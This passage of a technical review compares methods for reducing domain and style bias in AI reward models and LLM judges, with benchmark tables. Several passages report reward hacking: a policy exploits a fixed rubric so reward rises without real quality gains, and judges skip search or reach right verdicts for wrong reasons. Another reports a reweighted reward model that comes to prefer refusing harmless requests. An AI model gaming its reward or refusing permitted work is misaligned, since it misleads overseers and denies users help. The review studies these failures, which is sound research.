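2. Four large models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it follows the principle, and rank the answers.
3. A program extracts the longest ranking in which enough of the four models (three, for example) agree on the order of every pair.
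4. Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, learns to reproduce these rankings through GRPO, the method that SPCT also uses. Large mistakes cost more than small ones. If the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two answers costs more than swapping the last two.

The other 50 principles went into a new test set, RABench, which contains 1,002 rankings that two people checked. RewardAnything got 81.9 percent of the pairwise orderings right, compared with 71.3 percent for the original Qwen3-8B and 82.5 percent for GPT-4.1. Its scores varied little across domains, from 79.6 on maths to 84.4 on safety.

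This evenness is weaker evidence about domain bias than it looks. RABench measures how well an answer follows a principle, so a maths item may test a solution for an encouraging tone rather than correctness. In addition, the same four models labelled the training data and the test, and three of them are among the models being tested.

RM-Bench is a better test because other researchers built it and its labels don't depend on the principle. Yu and colleagues told the judge to put factual correctness above style and length. They gave the same principle to models they compared it with, including Qwen3-8B. Here is the accuracy in percent (style favours the right answer on Easy pairs and the wrong one on Hard pairs):

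| | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (scalar) | 69.3 | 62.1 | 53.4 | 96.0 | 89.3 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.5 | 77.1 | 57.0 | 84.4 | 76.4 | 74.4 |
| RewardAnything-8B | 76.7 | 90.3 | 75.2 | 90.2 | 89.4 | 84.4 |

The scalar model loses 36.7 points when style favours the wrong answer, while RewardAnything loses 5.0. A stated principle can help because it gives the judge an explicit instruction about whether correctness or style matters more when a long, well-formatted answer is wrong and a short one is right.

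However, Qwen3-8B loses only 2.0 points without any of this training, so the training didn't create the resistance to style. That resistance may come from the principle or from Qwen3's general ability to reason, and running Qwen3-8B without the principle would help to tell which. Training did make the judge much more accurate, especially on code and maths, and narrowed the gap between its best and worst domains from 27.4 points to 15.1.

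Yu and colleagues also report the best overall score on RM-Bench, 86.4, but their four domain scores average only 83.1. The 86.4 is apparently weighted toward domains with more prompts, whereas the 83.9 they list for the runner-up, a 32-billion-parameter judge from the RM-R1 family, is a plain average of its domain scores. RM-R1 is slightly ahead on plain averages, but it has four times as many parameters.

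### Many criteria or one careful check

*Beyond Length Scaling* presents Mix-GRM, a pairwise judge that learns two ways of reasoning. In breadth reasoning, it compares the responses on many criteria. In depth reasoning, it first solves the problem itself, then uses its solution to assess the responses, usually on no more than three criteria.

The researchers created breadth examples by sampling several critiques of the same pair, splitting them into separate criteria with a verdict on each, and merging the duplicates. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 9,000 examples, using breadth examples for matters of preference and depth examples for questions with a correct answer. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 21,000 pairs, rewarding only the final verdict.

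They also trained judges on breadth alone, on depth alone, and on ordinary unstructured critiques. The table gives average accuracy on preference and correctness items from five test sets.

| Reasoning | Preference, after fine-tuning | Correctness, after fine-tuning | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
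| Breadth only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Both (Mix-GRM) | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After fine-tuning, each critique style improves results on its matching type of task and worsens them on the other. Compared with unstructured critiques, breadth critiques score 1.1 points higher on preference tasks and 2.0 lower on correctness tasks, while depth critiques score 2.3 lower on preference and 0.6 higher on correctness.

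After reinforcement learning, however, depth catches up with breadth on preference and beats it by 6.2 points on correctness, so a mismatch now hurts only when breadth is used for correctness. A developer limited to one style should choose depth. Using both adds another 1.6 points on preference and 1.0 on correctness.

Two published cases show how a judge can fail when its criteria don't fit the task. In one, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and the more detailed response is in English. The depth judge focuses on the historical content and picks the English response, while the breadth judge detects the language mismatch. In the other, a multiple-choice chemistry question, the breadth judge picks a wrong answer because that answer discusses every option, while the depth judge works out the reaction and picks the right one.

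Mix-GRM chooses a style without being told which to use. Its style matched the kind of task 73 percent of the time after fine-tuning and 95 percent after reinforcement learning, although the reward didn't score style.

The researchers acknowledge that two categories are too coarse for some tasks, such as writing a research report, which has to be both accurate and well written. Depth reasoning also depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. On PPE, Mix-GRM scored 64.8, only slightly higher than the judge with unstructured critiques, which scored 64.0.

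### Criteria written before reading the responses

A judge that sees the responses before writing its criteria can choose criteria that suit the response it already prefers. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the judge write its criteria from the prompt alone. The judge then uses the same criteria to score each response separately, from 0 to 10 in half points.

The first test used Qwen3-Max, a large general-purpose model. Sharing one list of criteria across all responses to a prompt beat writing a new list for each response by 0.3 points on RewardBench, 1.0 on RewardBench 2 and 1.5 on RM-Bench. These test sets have two, four and six responses per prompt, so sharing a list may matter more when there are more responses to compare, though three test sets are too few to be sure.

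They then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge, CE-RM-4B, to write more useful criteria. For each training prompt, the judge writes four lists of criteria. It uses each list to score the chosen and rejected responses twice each. The list's reward is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response scores higher.

Suppose one list leads to scores of 7 and 8 for the chosen response and 6 and 7.5 for the rejected one. The chosen response wins three of the four comparisons, so the list earns 0.75. The evaluation that gave the 8 earns 1, because 8 beats both rejected scores, and the evaluation that gave the 7 earns 0.5, because 7 beats only the 6. Over many prompts, the judge learns to write criteria that separate good responses from bad ones, even though it can't see the responses when it writes the criteria.

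CE-RM-4B scored 69.7 percent on PPE Correctness, about 10 points more than the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM. It also has a newer base model, so the criteria may not explain the difference. Hu and colleagues report overall scores of 89.0 on RewardBench, 74.6 on RewardBench 2, 79.8 on RM-Bench and 73.7 on JudgeBench, but no results by domain, so it's unclear whether the judge is more even across domains or just better on average.

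One experiment separates the judge's skill at writing criteria from its skill at applying them. After the initial fine-tuning, the judge's accuracy averaged 76.5 percent across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The fully trained judge reached 80.0 percent when it applied criteria written by that earlier version, and 81.1 percent when it applied its own. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from applying criteria better, and the rest from writing better ones.

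### Criteria drawn from the differences between responses

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice in *RIGHTDIFF*, arguing that the criteria that matter often become clear only after reading both responses. If two answers to a tax question cite the right law but only one gets the deadline right, the deadline should decide the comparison, but a list of criteria written in advance might not include it.

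RightDiff is a pairwise judge that lists the differences between two responses and labels each as material or immaterial. Differences in facts, reasoning or how well the responses follow instructions are material. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt specifies them. RightDiff then turns the material differences into a rubric, assesses both responses on each item, and picks a winner.

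A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, wrote the training examples. When it wrote the rubric, it was given the prompt and the list of differences but not the responses, so it couldn't base criteria on other features of a response it preferred. The trained judge lacks this protection because it does all four steps in one pass with both responses in its input.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge for choosing the right response for the right reasons:

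reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (total match with the reference evidence / number of reference items)

The reference evidence is a list of material differences and criteria from the larger model's checked judgements. Another model measures how well the judge's claims match it. Each claim can match only one reference item, and claims beyond the number of reference items don't count. Suppose there are three reference items and the judge makes five claims, so only the first three count. If they match with strengths of 0.9, 0.6 and 0, the reward is 0.5 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

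The limit on claims matters. Without it, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

Here are RightDiff's results next to those of JudgeLRM, a generative judge built on the same base model but trained to maximise the accuracy of its verdicts:

| | RewardBench: Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RM-Bench: Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | 96.6 | 60.5 | 77.8 | 93.7 | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 |
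| RightDiff-Qwen3-8B | 89.4 | 82.6 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 |

RightDiff performs much more evenly across RewardBench domains than JudgeLRM, with scores that span 6.8 points rather than 36.1. It scores about 20 points higher on difficult conversations, but 10.5 lower on maths and 7.2 lower on easy chat. The two judges also had different training data, so the design may not explain all of these differences. Code remains RightDiff's weakest domain, as it was for DeepSeek-GRM.

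Hu and colleagues compared criteria written from the prompt with criteria written separately for each response. They did not test criteria based on both responses together, so there is no direct comparison of CE-RM's approach with RightDiff's. The choice between them may depend on the use, because CE-RM can score any number of responses on one scale, whereas RightDiff can only compare two.

### Turning a weighted rubric into a reward

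A rubric can also be a fixed checklist for one prompt, written by an expert or a strong language model. The simplest way to turn it into a reward is to have a judge mark each item as met or not, then divide the weight of the items met by the total weight:

reward = Σ (weight × met) / Σ weight, where met is 1 or 0

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn:

| Item | Weight | Response A | Response B |
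|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 4 | Yes | No |
| Warns against using ice | 3 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 10/13 = 0.77 | 9/13 = 0.69 |

Reinforcement learning would favour response A, but swapping the weights of 4 and 3 would reverse the order.

Rubrics as Rewards, an influential method of this kind, can score a response without combining separate scores for each criterion. According to Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a judge reads the prompt, one response and the whole rubric, and returns a number between 0 and 1. They found that a policy can learn to exploit a fixed rubric. In their creative-writing runs, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the quality of the stories did not consistently improve on an outside test.

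An alternative design uses one list of criteria for a whole domain and adds a new criterion every 100 training steps. For each criterion, a frozen copy of the starting model compares each response with the others for the same prompt, and the response's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest equally.

In creative writing, human judges preferred the work of a model trained this way to that of the original model 70.5 percent of the time. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, the trained model improved on the original by 14.6 percent. It also beat a model trained with a separate rubric for each prompt, so tailoring criteria to the prompt isn't always the best option. But the two methods also compare responses and weight criteria differently, and either difference could explain the result.

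### Judges that look things up

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to look up facts it lacks in Wikipedia, scientific preprints and medical papers before choosing between two long answers. The judge doesn't write a rubric. It compares the answers mostly on factual accuracy, and the new part is the use of search to check it.

The training pairs required no human labels. A language model wrote a question based on a document, and a model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without it. The answer written with the document became the chosen response. This process produced about 27,000 pairs.

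During training, the judge earns 1 point for a correct verdict, plus 0.5 if it used the right search tool, and nothing for a wrong verdict. When the researchers removed the bonus for searching, the judge avoided searching and guessed. When they gave the bonus even for wrong verdicts, it searched far too much.

On new pairs made in the same way, accuracy in percent was:

| | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine |
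|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search | 76.4 | 58.6 | 53.4 |
| RM-R1, trained on the same pairs, no search | 66.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 |
| OpenReward-7B | 93.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |

OpenReward and RM-R1 learned from the same pairs, so the comparison between them suggests that search matters. However, the labels show only which answer was written with access to the document, and that answer may not always be better. Without search, DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the labels on just 33 percent of the medical pairs. Random guessing would score about 50 percent, so something about the rejected answers must have led the model to favour them. Some of them may have been better. OpenReward may also have learned to recognise the style of answers written from a document.

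Its advantage on other tests is smaller. It averaged 78.5 percent on RewardBench and the older PandaLM test set, against 78.1 for RRM-7B, a judge that doesn't search. Its 9-point lead over RM-R1 on RewardBench is also doubtful, because Hu and colleagues give RM-R1 68.3 there, while Chen and colleagues list 85.2 for the 7-billion-parameter version built on the same base model. Such discrepancies make it risky to rank these designs by comparing scores from different papers.

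Tools can introduce their own domain bias. CE-RM found that giving its judge tools improved its performance on maths, code and factual questions but made it worse at general chat. A judge that searches for evidence also has to learn when evidence is irrelevant.

### Does the bias move into the criteria?

A common objection to all these designs is that they may only move the bias into the criteria. A scalar model that prefers long answers could be replaced by a judge that puts "thoroughness" at the top of every list of criteria and scores answers accordingly.

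This could happen differently in each design:

| Design | Who sets the criteria | How the judge applies them | How a bias could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything | The user | Ranks all responses together | The user leaves out a priority or gets it wrong |
| Mix-GRM | The judge | Compares many criteria, or solves the problem first | It counts superficial merits on a question of fact |
| CE-RM | The judge, from the prompt | Scores each response separately | It asks for the same qualities in every domain |
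| RightDiff | The judge, from the differences | Compares two responses item by item | It treats a superficial difference as material, or the reverse |
| Weighted rubric | An expert or language model | Checks items and adds up weights | The weights favour what is easy to satisfy |
| OpenReward | The designers, through the training labels | Searches, then compares | The labels reward a style of answer |

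The clearest evidence for the objection comes from Yu and colleagues, who tested RewardAnything on RM-Bench's Hard pairs with different principles. It scored 82.5 percent when the principle was to consider only correctness, and 81.6 percent when length was only a tie-breaker. It did notably worse when the principle made length and correctness equally important. The sensible-sounding "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" led to lower accuracy than the nearly empty "Good responses are preferred." The judge was the same each time, so the principle alone caused these differences.

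RightDiff provides evidence that training can make the problem worse. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, the share of verdicts that were correct but lacked the right supporting evidence rose from 11.5 to 21.6 percent. A developer who checked only RewardBench would have seen accuracy rise by 1.2 points, but on RM-Bench, where style is often misleading, accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

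A bias in written criteria is at least visible, and fixing it may take one sentence instead of a new dataset, but someone has to notice the bias first. The most detailed principle that Yu and colleagues tested is that a short correct answer always beats a long incorrect one, which is exactly what the Hard pairs test. A user who doesn't know that a judge overrates hedging wouldn't think to write a rule about it.

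Another reply is that developers can train the criteria too. RightDiff's full reward cut the share of correct but poorly supported verdicts to 5.1 percent. But the reference evidence came from another language model, which used the designers' definition of which differences are material. That definition treats most differences in style as immaterial, which is reasonable for maths but questionable for poetry. Neither of RightDiff's two main test sets has a creative-writing domain, where this problem could show up.

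A judge that writes its criteria before reading the responses can't tailor the criteria to a response it prefers. But CE-RM rewards criteria that agree with the preference labels, so a criterion based on a spurious cue can still earn a high reward. The same can happen in DeepSeek-GRM's training.

CE-RM's results also help show how much the choice of criteria matters. Hu and colleagues had the judge score the same responses repeatedly. The variance of the scores was 0.181 when it kept the same criteria and 0.441 when it wrote new ones each time, so more than half of the variance in the second case came from the criteria. Before training, the figures were 0.621 and 1.423. Training made the scores much more stable, but the criteria still accounted for a similar share of the variance.

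The objection is therefore right that criteria can carry a bias, and a badly chosen principle can do a lot of damage. Criteria that judges write themselves seem to have a smaller average effect on accuracy. Better criteria added 1.1 points in CE-RM, and writing principles added 2.4 points in DeepSeek-GRM. The effect could still be large in one domain.

To test whether a judge's criteria contribute to domain bias, researchers could collect the criteria it writes for chat, code and safety prompts and count how often detail, warmth or caution appears in each domain. They could then have experts replace the criteria in one domain at a time. If accuracy on code rose sharply with expert criteria, the judge's own criteria would be a source of domain bias. If accuracy barely changed, the more likely problem would be that the judge can't identify which program works.

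## Can data, training mixture or rescaling reduce the bias?

Changes to the data, training mixture or score scale can reduce domain bias, but most of these methods fix only one kind, and some introduce new biases. A developer can select or reweight the preference pairs, train a separate judge for each domain and then combine the judges, or rescale the scores before the policy learns from them. Most of these methods also work for scalar reward models, which can't take principles as input or generate them.

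### Collecting and selecting more pairs

The simplest remedy is better data. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a series of scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its developers used human and machine labour to select 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million.

The RM-Bench scores below are from Wang and colleagues, who took them from the developers' paper. The last column shows the style gap, which is the accuracy on Easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, minus the accuracy on Hard pairs, where style favours the wrong one.

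| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (older series) | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

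The smallest V2 model beats an older model 45 times its size on all three splits. The data probably explain most of its advantage, although Qwen3 is also a newer base model than Gemma 2. The base model matters too, since the Llama version is 16.4 points more accurate on Hard pairs than the Qwen version of the same size.

It's less clear that discarding pairs helped, because the model trained on the 40-million-pair set has the smallest gap. Quantity may have mattered more than selection if the developers used the other 14 million pairs unchanged, but if they corrected the labels first, curation still helped reduce the gap.

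A reward model with a small style gap can still perform unevenly across domains. The Llama version trained on 26 million pairs is far better at judging relevance than at checking precise instructions, and it came last in Luo and colleagues' competition. Wang and colleagues also cite Fein and others (2026), who found persistent biases, including length bias and sycophancy, in five reward models. Their tests included the V2 series.

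### Reweighting the pairs a developer already has

Few developers can collect millions of pairs. Patterning, the method Wang and colleagues tested, keeps the dataset and changes how much each pair counts. It has five steps.

1. Train a reward model on the unmodified data. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 pairs.
2. Sample many slightly altered copies of the trained model, favouring copies that still fit the training data. Record their losses on the training pairs and on each RM-Bench split.
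3. For each pair and split, calculate the susceptibility, an estimate of how the split's loss would respond to extra weight on that pair.
4. Choose a target change in the split losses, and calculate the pair weights that should produce it.
5. Retrain the reward model from the start with these weights.

The third step uses a covariance:

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

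Suppose the altered copies that do better than usual on a certain pair tend to do worse on the Hard split. The two losses then move in opposite directions, so the covariance is negative and the susceptibility is positive. More weight on that pair should therefore raise the Hard loss, which a developer could try to lower by giving the pair less weight.

The fourth step runs this in reverse. Let χ be the table of all susceptibilities, with a row for each split and a column for each pair. Then

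weight of pair j = 1 + α · (χ⁺ · target)ⱼ

where α sets the strength of the intervention and χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which finds the smallest overall change in weights that should produce the target. The main target was (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard. It deliberately raises the loss on Easy pairs, because a reward model that relies less on style has to give up the accuracy that style provided there. The formula gave negative weights to 5.3 percent of the pairs, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those.

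The theory behind the formula covers only small changes in weights, and these changes were large. Wang and colleagues accept that the theory doesn't guarantee the result for changes this large, so the evidence for the method is the outcome of retraining.

Over five training runs, the reward model gained an average of 14.2 points on Hard pairs but lost almost the same amount on Easy pairs and 1.5 points on Normal pairs, where style doesn't help. It therefore relied less on style but did not judge content more accurately.

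### One target for every domain

The effects differ greatly between domains, which the averages don't show. The table gives the style gap (Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy) and the Normal accuracy before and after patterning. A negative gap means the model has started to favour the plainer response. The three-part target is the one above, and the fifteen-part target sets a separate goal for each split in each domain.

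| Domain | Style gap: original | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target | Normal accuracy: original | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 | 46.5 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 77.7 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 | 39.7 | 52.2 | 52.9 | 52.0 |
| Maths | 67.3 | 42.1 | 27.4 | 60.6 | 58.4 | 58.8 |
| Safety, harmful requests | 2.2 | −7.0 | 0.6 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Safety, harmless requests | 21.4 | −36.9 | 9.9 | 92.2 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

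The three-part target removed the style gap in chat, left the gap in code unchanged, and overcorrected badly on harmless requests that sound alarming. The range of style gaps across domains grew from 65.1 to 80.7 points. If domain bias means relying on a cue differently in different domains, this intervention increased it, even though the average bias fell.

Easy accuracy on the harmless requests fell by 44.1 points to 52.2 percent. Refusals are usually short, so a reward model that has learned to penalise length will tend to score them above the full answers that these requests should get.

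Wang and colleagues looked for training pairs with the same pattern, where the rejected response is a refusal and the chosen one has more than twice as many words. In one pair, the user asks how two story characters would quietly put out a campfire. The chosen response describes how they would do it, and the rejected one refuses.

The 2,112 such pairs made up under 3 percent of the data, and nearly all came from a safety dataset called WildGuard. Patterning had cut their average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. It had also swapped the labels of 27 percent of them, so retraining taught the model to prefer those refusals. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop on harmless requests shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3. The gain on Hard pairs was 14.6 points, slightly larger than before.

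The fifteen-part target prevents most of the problem. Accuracy on Easy pairs for harmless requests fell by only 1.7 points, while overall accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 10.2 points. The range of style gaps shrank to 45.9 points, so this version reduced domain bias.

The finer target lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.4 for the three-part target. The targets came from RM-Bench, so good results on that benchmark are partly to be expected, and the larger loss on RewardBench 2 suggests that the finer target fits RM-Bench more closely than it fits good judgement in general. The finer target also swapped the labels of 18.1 percent of the pairs, which may have contributed to the loss. RewardBench 2 isn't a fully independent test either, because the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings. Resetting 2,112 weights by hand kept the RewardBench 2 loss at 1.4 points, so finding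 the few pairs responsible may work better than adding more targets.

Neither version helped with code, where Normal accuracy stayed at about 52 percent. A reward model that can barely distinguish a working program from a broken one has little other basis for scoring them when it stops using style.

Reweighting pairs by length alone is simpler and might remove some of the bias. Wang and colleagues tried it at a matching strength. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose by 30 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 41 and the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4. They didn't tune this version, so a gentler one could do better. They also describe SteerRM, which requires no retraining and, at inference, suppresses internal features that respond to Markdown formatting. On one Llama-based model, it raised the score on Hard pairs by 10.3 points and lowered it on Easy pairs by 5.5. Patterning is more general because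 it can target any bias that a benchmark measures, even if nobody knows which internal feature causes it.

The weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B also worked for other sizes of Gemma 2, adding 16.0 points on Hard pairs for the 2B model and 13.6 for the 27B model. They added only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect of a training pair seems to depend partly on the model family.

### Training specialists first

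Even with well-chosen pairs, a single model has to learn several kinds of judging at once, and progress in one domain can undo progress in another. *RM-OPD* gives a formula for this. After one small training step on a mixture of domains, the loss on domain e changes by approximately

−η · [λₑ · |gₑ|² + Σ λ_d · (gₑ · g_d)], summed over the other domains d

Here η is the step size, λ is a domain's weight in the mixture, and g is the gradient of its loss, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The first term is the progress from the domain's own data. The second is the effect of the other domains' data, which is harmful when the gradients point in opposing directions.

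Suppose maths and safety each have a weight of 0.5, both gradients have length 1, and their dot product is −0.8. Each step lowers the maths loss by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, instead of the 0.5 it would without the safety gradient. If the safety gradient is twice as long, the dot product becomes −1.6 and the maths loss rises by 0.3, even though the combined loss still falls.

*RM-OPD* doesn't report measured gradients. Its evidence for this account is that maths accuracy dropped when safety was added to the mixture, but the drop has other possible explanations.

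The proposed remedy separates learning from combining:

1. Train a specialist judge for each domain with reinforcement learning.
2. Have a student judge, which starts from the same base model, write critiques of response pairs from all the domains.
3. Send each critique to the specialist for its domain, which calculates the probability that it would have given to each token.
4. Make a token more likely in the student if the specialist's probability was higher than the student's, and less likely if it was lower.

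The correction for each token (a word or word fragment) is ln(specialist's probability / student's probability). If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the correction is +1.10. If the specialist gives it 0.05 and the student gives it 0.4, the correction is −2.08. The student therefore gets feedback on every token instead of one reward for the verdict.

### A hidden imbalance in the mixture

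The student was trained on equal numbers of prompts from each domain, but critiques of maths answers were much longer, so maths supplied 63 percent of the tokens, code 22 percent and safety 15 percent. Because training averages over tokens, maths would have counted more than four times as much as safety. The researchers corrected this by multiplying each token's signal by the domain's target share divided by its actual share. With a target of one third each, the factors are about 0.53 for maths, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety.

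Without the correction, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and hardly changed on maths. The code result is fragile because most of the average drop comes from one of the four test sets, JudgeBench, where accuracy fell by 9.6 points, or seven of 73 pairs. On the largest code test, with 8,866 items, accuracy was 0.15 points higher without the correction. The safety result is more convincing because accuracy fell on all four test sets.

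Any generative judge whose training averages over tokens could have the same imbalance. A developer who balances the number of prompts may wrongly believe the mixture is even, and counting the tokens is an easy way to check.

### Does one model match the specialists?

Whether the student matches its specialists depends on the base model. These are average percent accuracies over 16 subsets of eight test suites. The specialist figures use each domain's own specialist.

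| Base model | Specialists | Mixed reinforcement learning | Student trained by specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.1 | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.4 | 71.5 | 75.4 |

The student model beats mixed training with both base models, by 3.3 and 4.0 points. With Qwen, combining domains still lowers performance. The student scores 2 points below the specialists, and on RewardBench 2's maths questions it scores 54.1 against the specialist's 62.8.

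Some of the student's advantage also comes from written criteria given only to the specialists. While scoring the critiques, each specialist had instructions for its domain, such as to solve a maths problem before comparing the answers. In a separate test on 12 of the subsets, giving the specialists these instructions raised the student's average accuracy by 1.7 points, about half of its lead over mixed training, and made its critiques about a quarter longer.

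Outside the three training domains, the results are mixed. The student scored 61.0 percent on RM-Bench's Normal chat pairs, compared with 59.4 for the untrained base model and 58.1 for the mixed judge. The chat domain has only 129 prompts, so these differences are well within the margin of error. On creative writing in RMB, the student beat the mixed judge by 5.3 points at picking the best of several responses but lost by 2.8 at comparing two. Because the direction of the difference depends on the test format, the creative writing results are weak evidence of a general improvement.

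The method also relies on dataset labels to choose a specialist. A request for code that could damage a computer belongs to both code and safety, but only one specialist would score the critique. If that specialist gives a wrong score with high confidence, the student learns the mistake.

### Merged models and mixtures of experts

Specialists can also be combined without training a student. Merging averages the weights of models that share a base. A mixture of experts keeps the specialised parts and uses a small network, called a gate, to set how much each part counts for a given prompt.

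Merging experts and combining them with a gate could give different results. Suppose a linear chat expert has a weight of +1 on length and a linear safety expert has a weight of −1. The merged model has a weight of 0, so length doesn't affect its scores in either domain. A gate can keep both rules if it recognises the domain, but it could wrongly send a question about killing a frozen process to the safety expert. An expert with larger gaps between its scores would also dominate the mixture unless the developer put the experts on a common scale.

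ArmoRM, a scalar reward model based on Llama 3 8B, uses a gate to weight its ratings on different objectives. In the RM-Bench results that Wang and colleagues reproduce, its style gap is 24.6 points, roughly half that of the older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, with almost the same Normal accuracy (71.5 against 71.9). But the two models have different base models and training data, so the gate may not explain the smaller gap. *RM-OPD* compares its student with mixed training and with the separate specialists, but not with a merged or gated version of those specialists. Averaging the specialists' weights would be a useful baseline that takes little compute.

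### Rescaling scores during policy training

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and change how its scores are used to train the policy. GRPO already does this to some extent. It subtracts the mean score for each prompt and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any offset that depends only on the prompt.

Lv, Mei and colleagues propose dividing by a figure for the whole task instead in *GoLongRL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on long documents. They calculate the standard deviation σ for each prompt, then combine these within each task:

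task standard deviation = √(mean of σ² over the task's prompts)

This invented example has two prompts per domain and four responses per prompt. The last three columns show the advantage of the best response, meaning how strongly training reinforces it.

| Prompt | Scores | Mean subtracted only | Divided by the prompt's deviation | Divided by the task's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 12, 10, 10, 8 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.99 |
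| Maths 2 | 10.2, 10, 10, 9.8 | 0.20 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Poem 1 | 0.2, 0, 0, −0.2 | 0.20 | 1.41 | 1.99 |
| Poem 2 | 0.02, 0, 0, −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

All three methods remove the ten-point offset between maths and poetry. If the developer only subtracts the mean, maths still has ten times as much influence on training as poetry. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation gives all four prompts equal influence, including those where the responses are almost equally good. Dividing by the task's standard deviation balances the two domains and keeps the differences between prompts within each domain.

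Lv and colleagues measured the average size of the advantages on each of nine tasks and how much that average varied between tasks. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.54 when they only subtracted the mean, 0.34 when they also divided by the prompt's standard deviation, and 0.18 when they divided by the task's instead. The effect on the trained model was much smaller. Dividing by the task's standard deviation, together with a second change that gives more weight to successes on hard prompts, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on long-document tests from 62.2 to 63.0.

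Their rewards came from rules, such as exact matches with a known answer, so it made sense to give the tasks similar influence. A learned reward model may be much more reliable in one domain than in another, and rescaling doesn't correct for that. For example, a model might pick the better of two maths answers 90 percent of the time, but the better of two poems only 55 percent of the time. With two responses per prompt, GRPO gives one an advantage of +1 and the other −1 in both domains. The better response therefore gets an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in maths but only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 in poetry. The poetry updates are as large as the maths updates but favour the better response only an eighth as much on average, and the rest is noise or the effect of a spurious cue.

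Dividing by the deviation can also hide uncertainty about which response is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2 points means an 88 percent chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scored response, while a gap of 0.2 means 55 percent. Small gaps in poetry may therefore reflect real uncertainty, which is lost when they are stretched to match the gaps in maths. *ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to route questions to other language models, gives more weight to prompts with more varied rewards, then normalises by dataset. The weighting restores some of the information within each dataset, but the normalisation still removes differences in scale between datasets.

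Rescaling also cannot correct a wrong ranking, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number never changes the order. If a reward model gives 1.2 to a warm answer that says 91 is prime and 1.0 to the correct one, normalisation turns these scores into +1 and −1. The policy still learns the wrong answer, and the training signal favours it as strongly as if the original gap had been 5 points instead of 0.2.

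One option is to shrink the advantages in each domain according to the reward model's measured accuracy there, for example by multiplying them by 2 × accuracy − 1. Accuracies of 90% and 55% would give factors of 0.8 and 0.1. This requires labelled test pairs from each domain. It also only limits the damage in domains where the reward model is weak, because the policy would learn little there.

### Costs, data needs and side effects

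| Remedy | Data needed | Main cost | Side effect or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curation at scale | Millions of preference pairs | Human and machine labelling | Accuracy still uneven across domains |
| Patterning | Existing pairs and a benchmark that measures the bias | About 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, plus retraining | Preference for refusing harmless requests, or a larger loss on RewardBench 2 |
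| Specialists and a student | About 25,000 pairs for each domain | Four training runs for three domains | Mixed results outside the trained domains |
| Balancing tokens by domain | Domain labels | Almost nothing | No clear loss in the one test |
| Normalising by task | Task labels | Almost nothing | Amplified noise where the reward model is unreliable |

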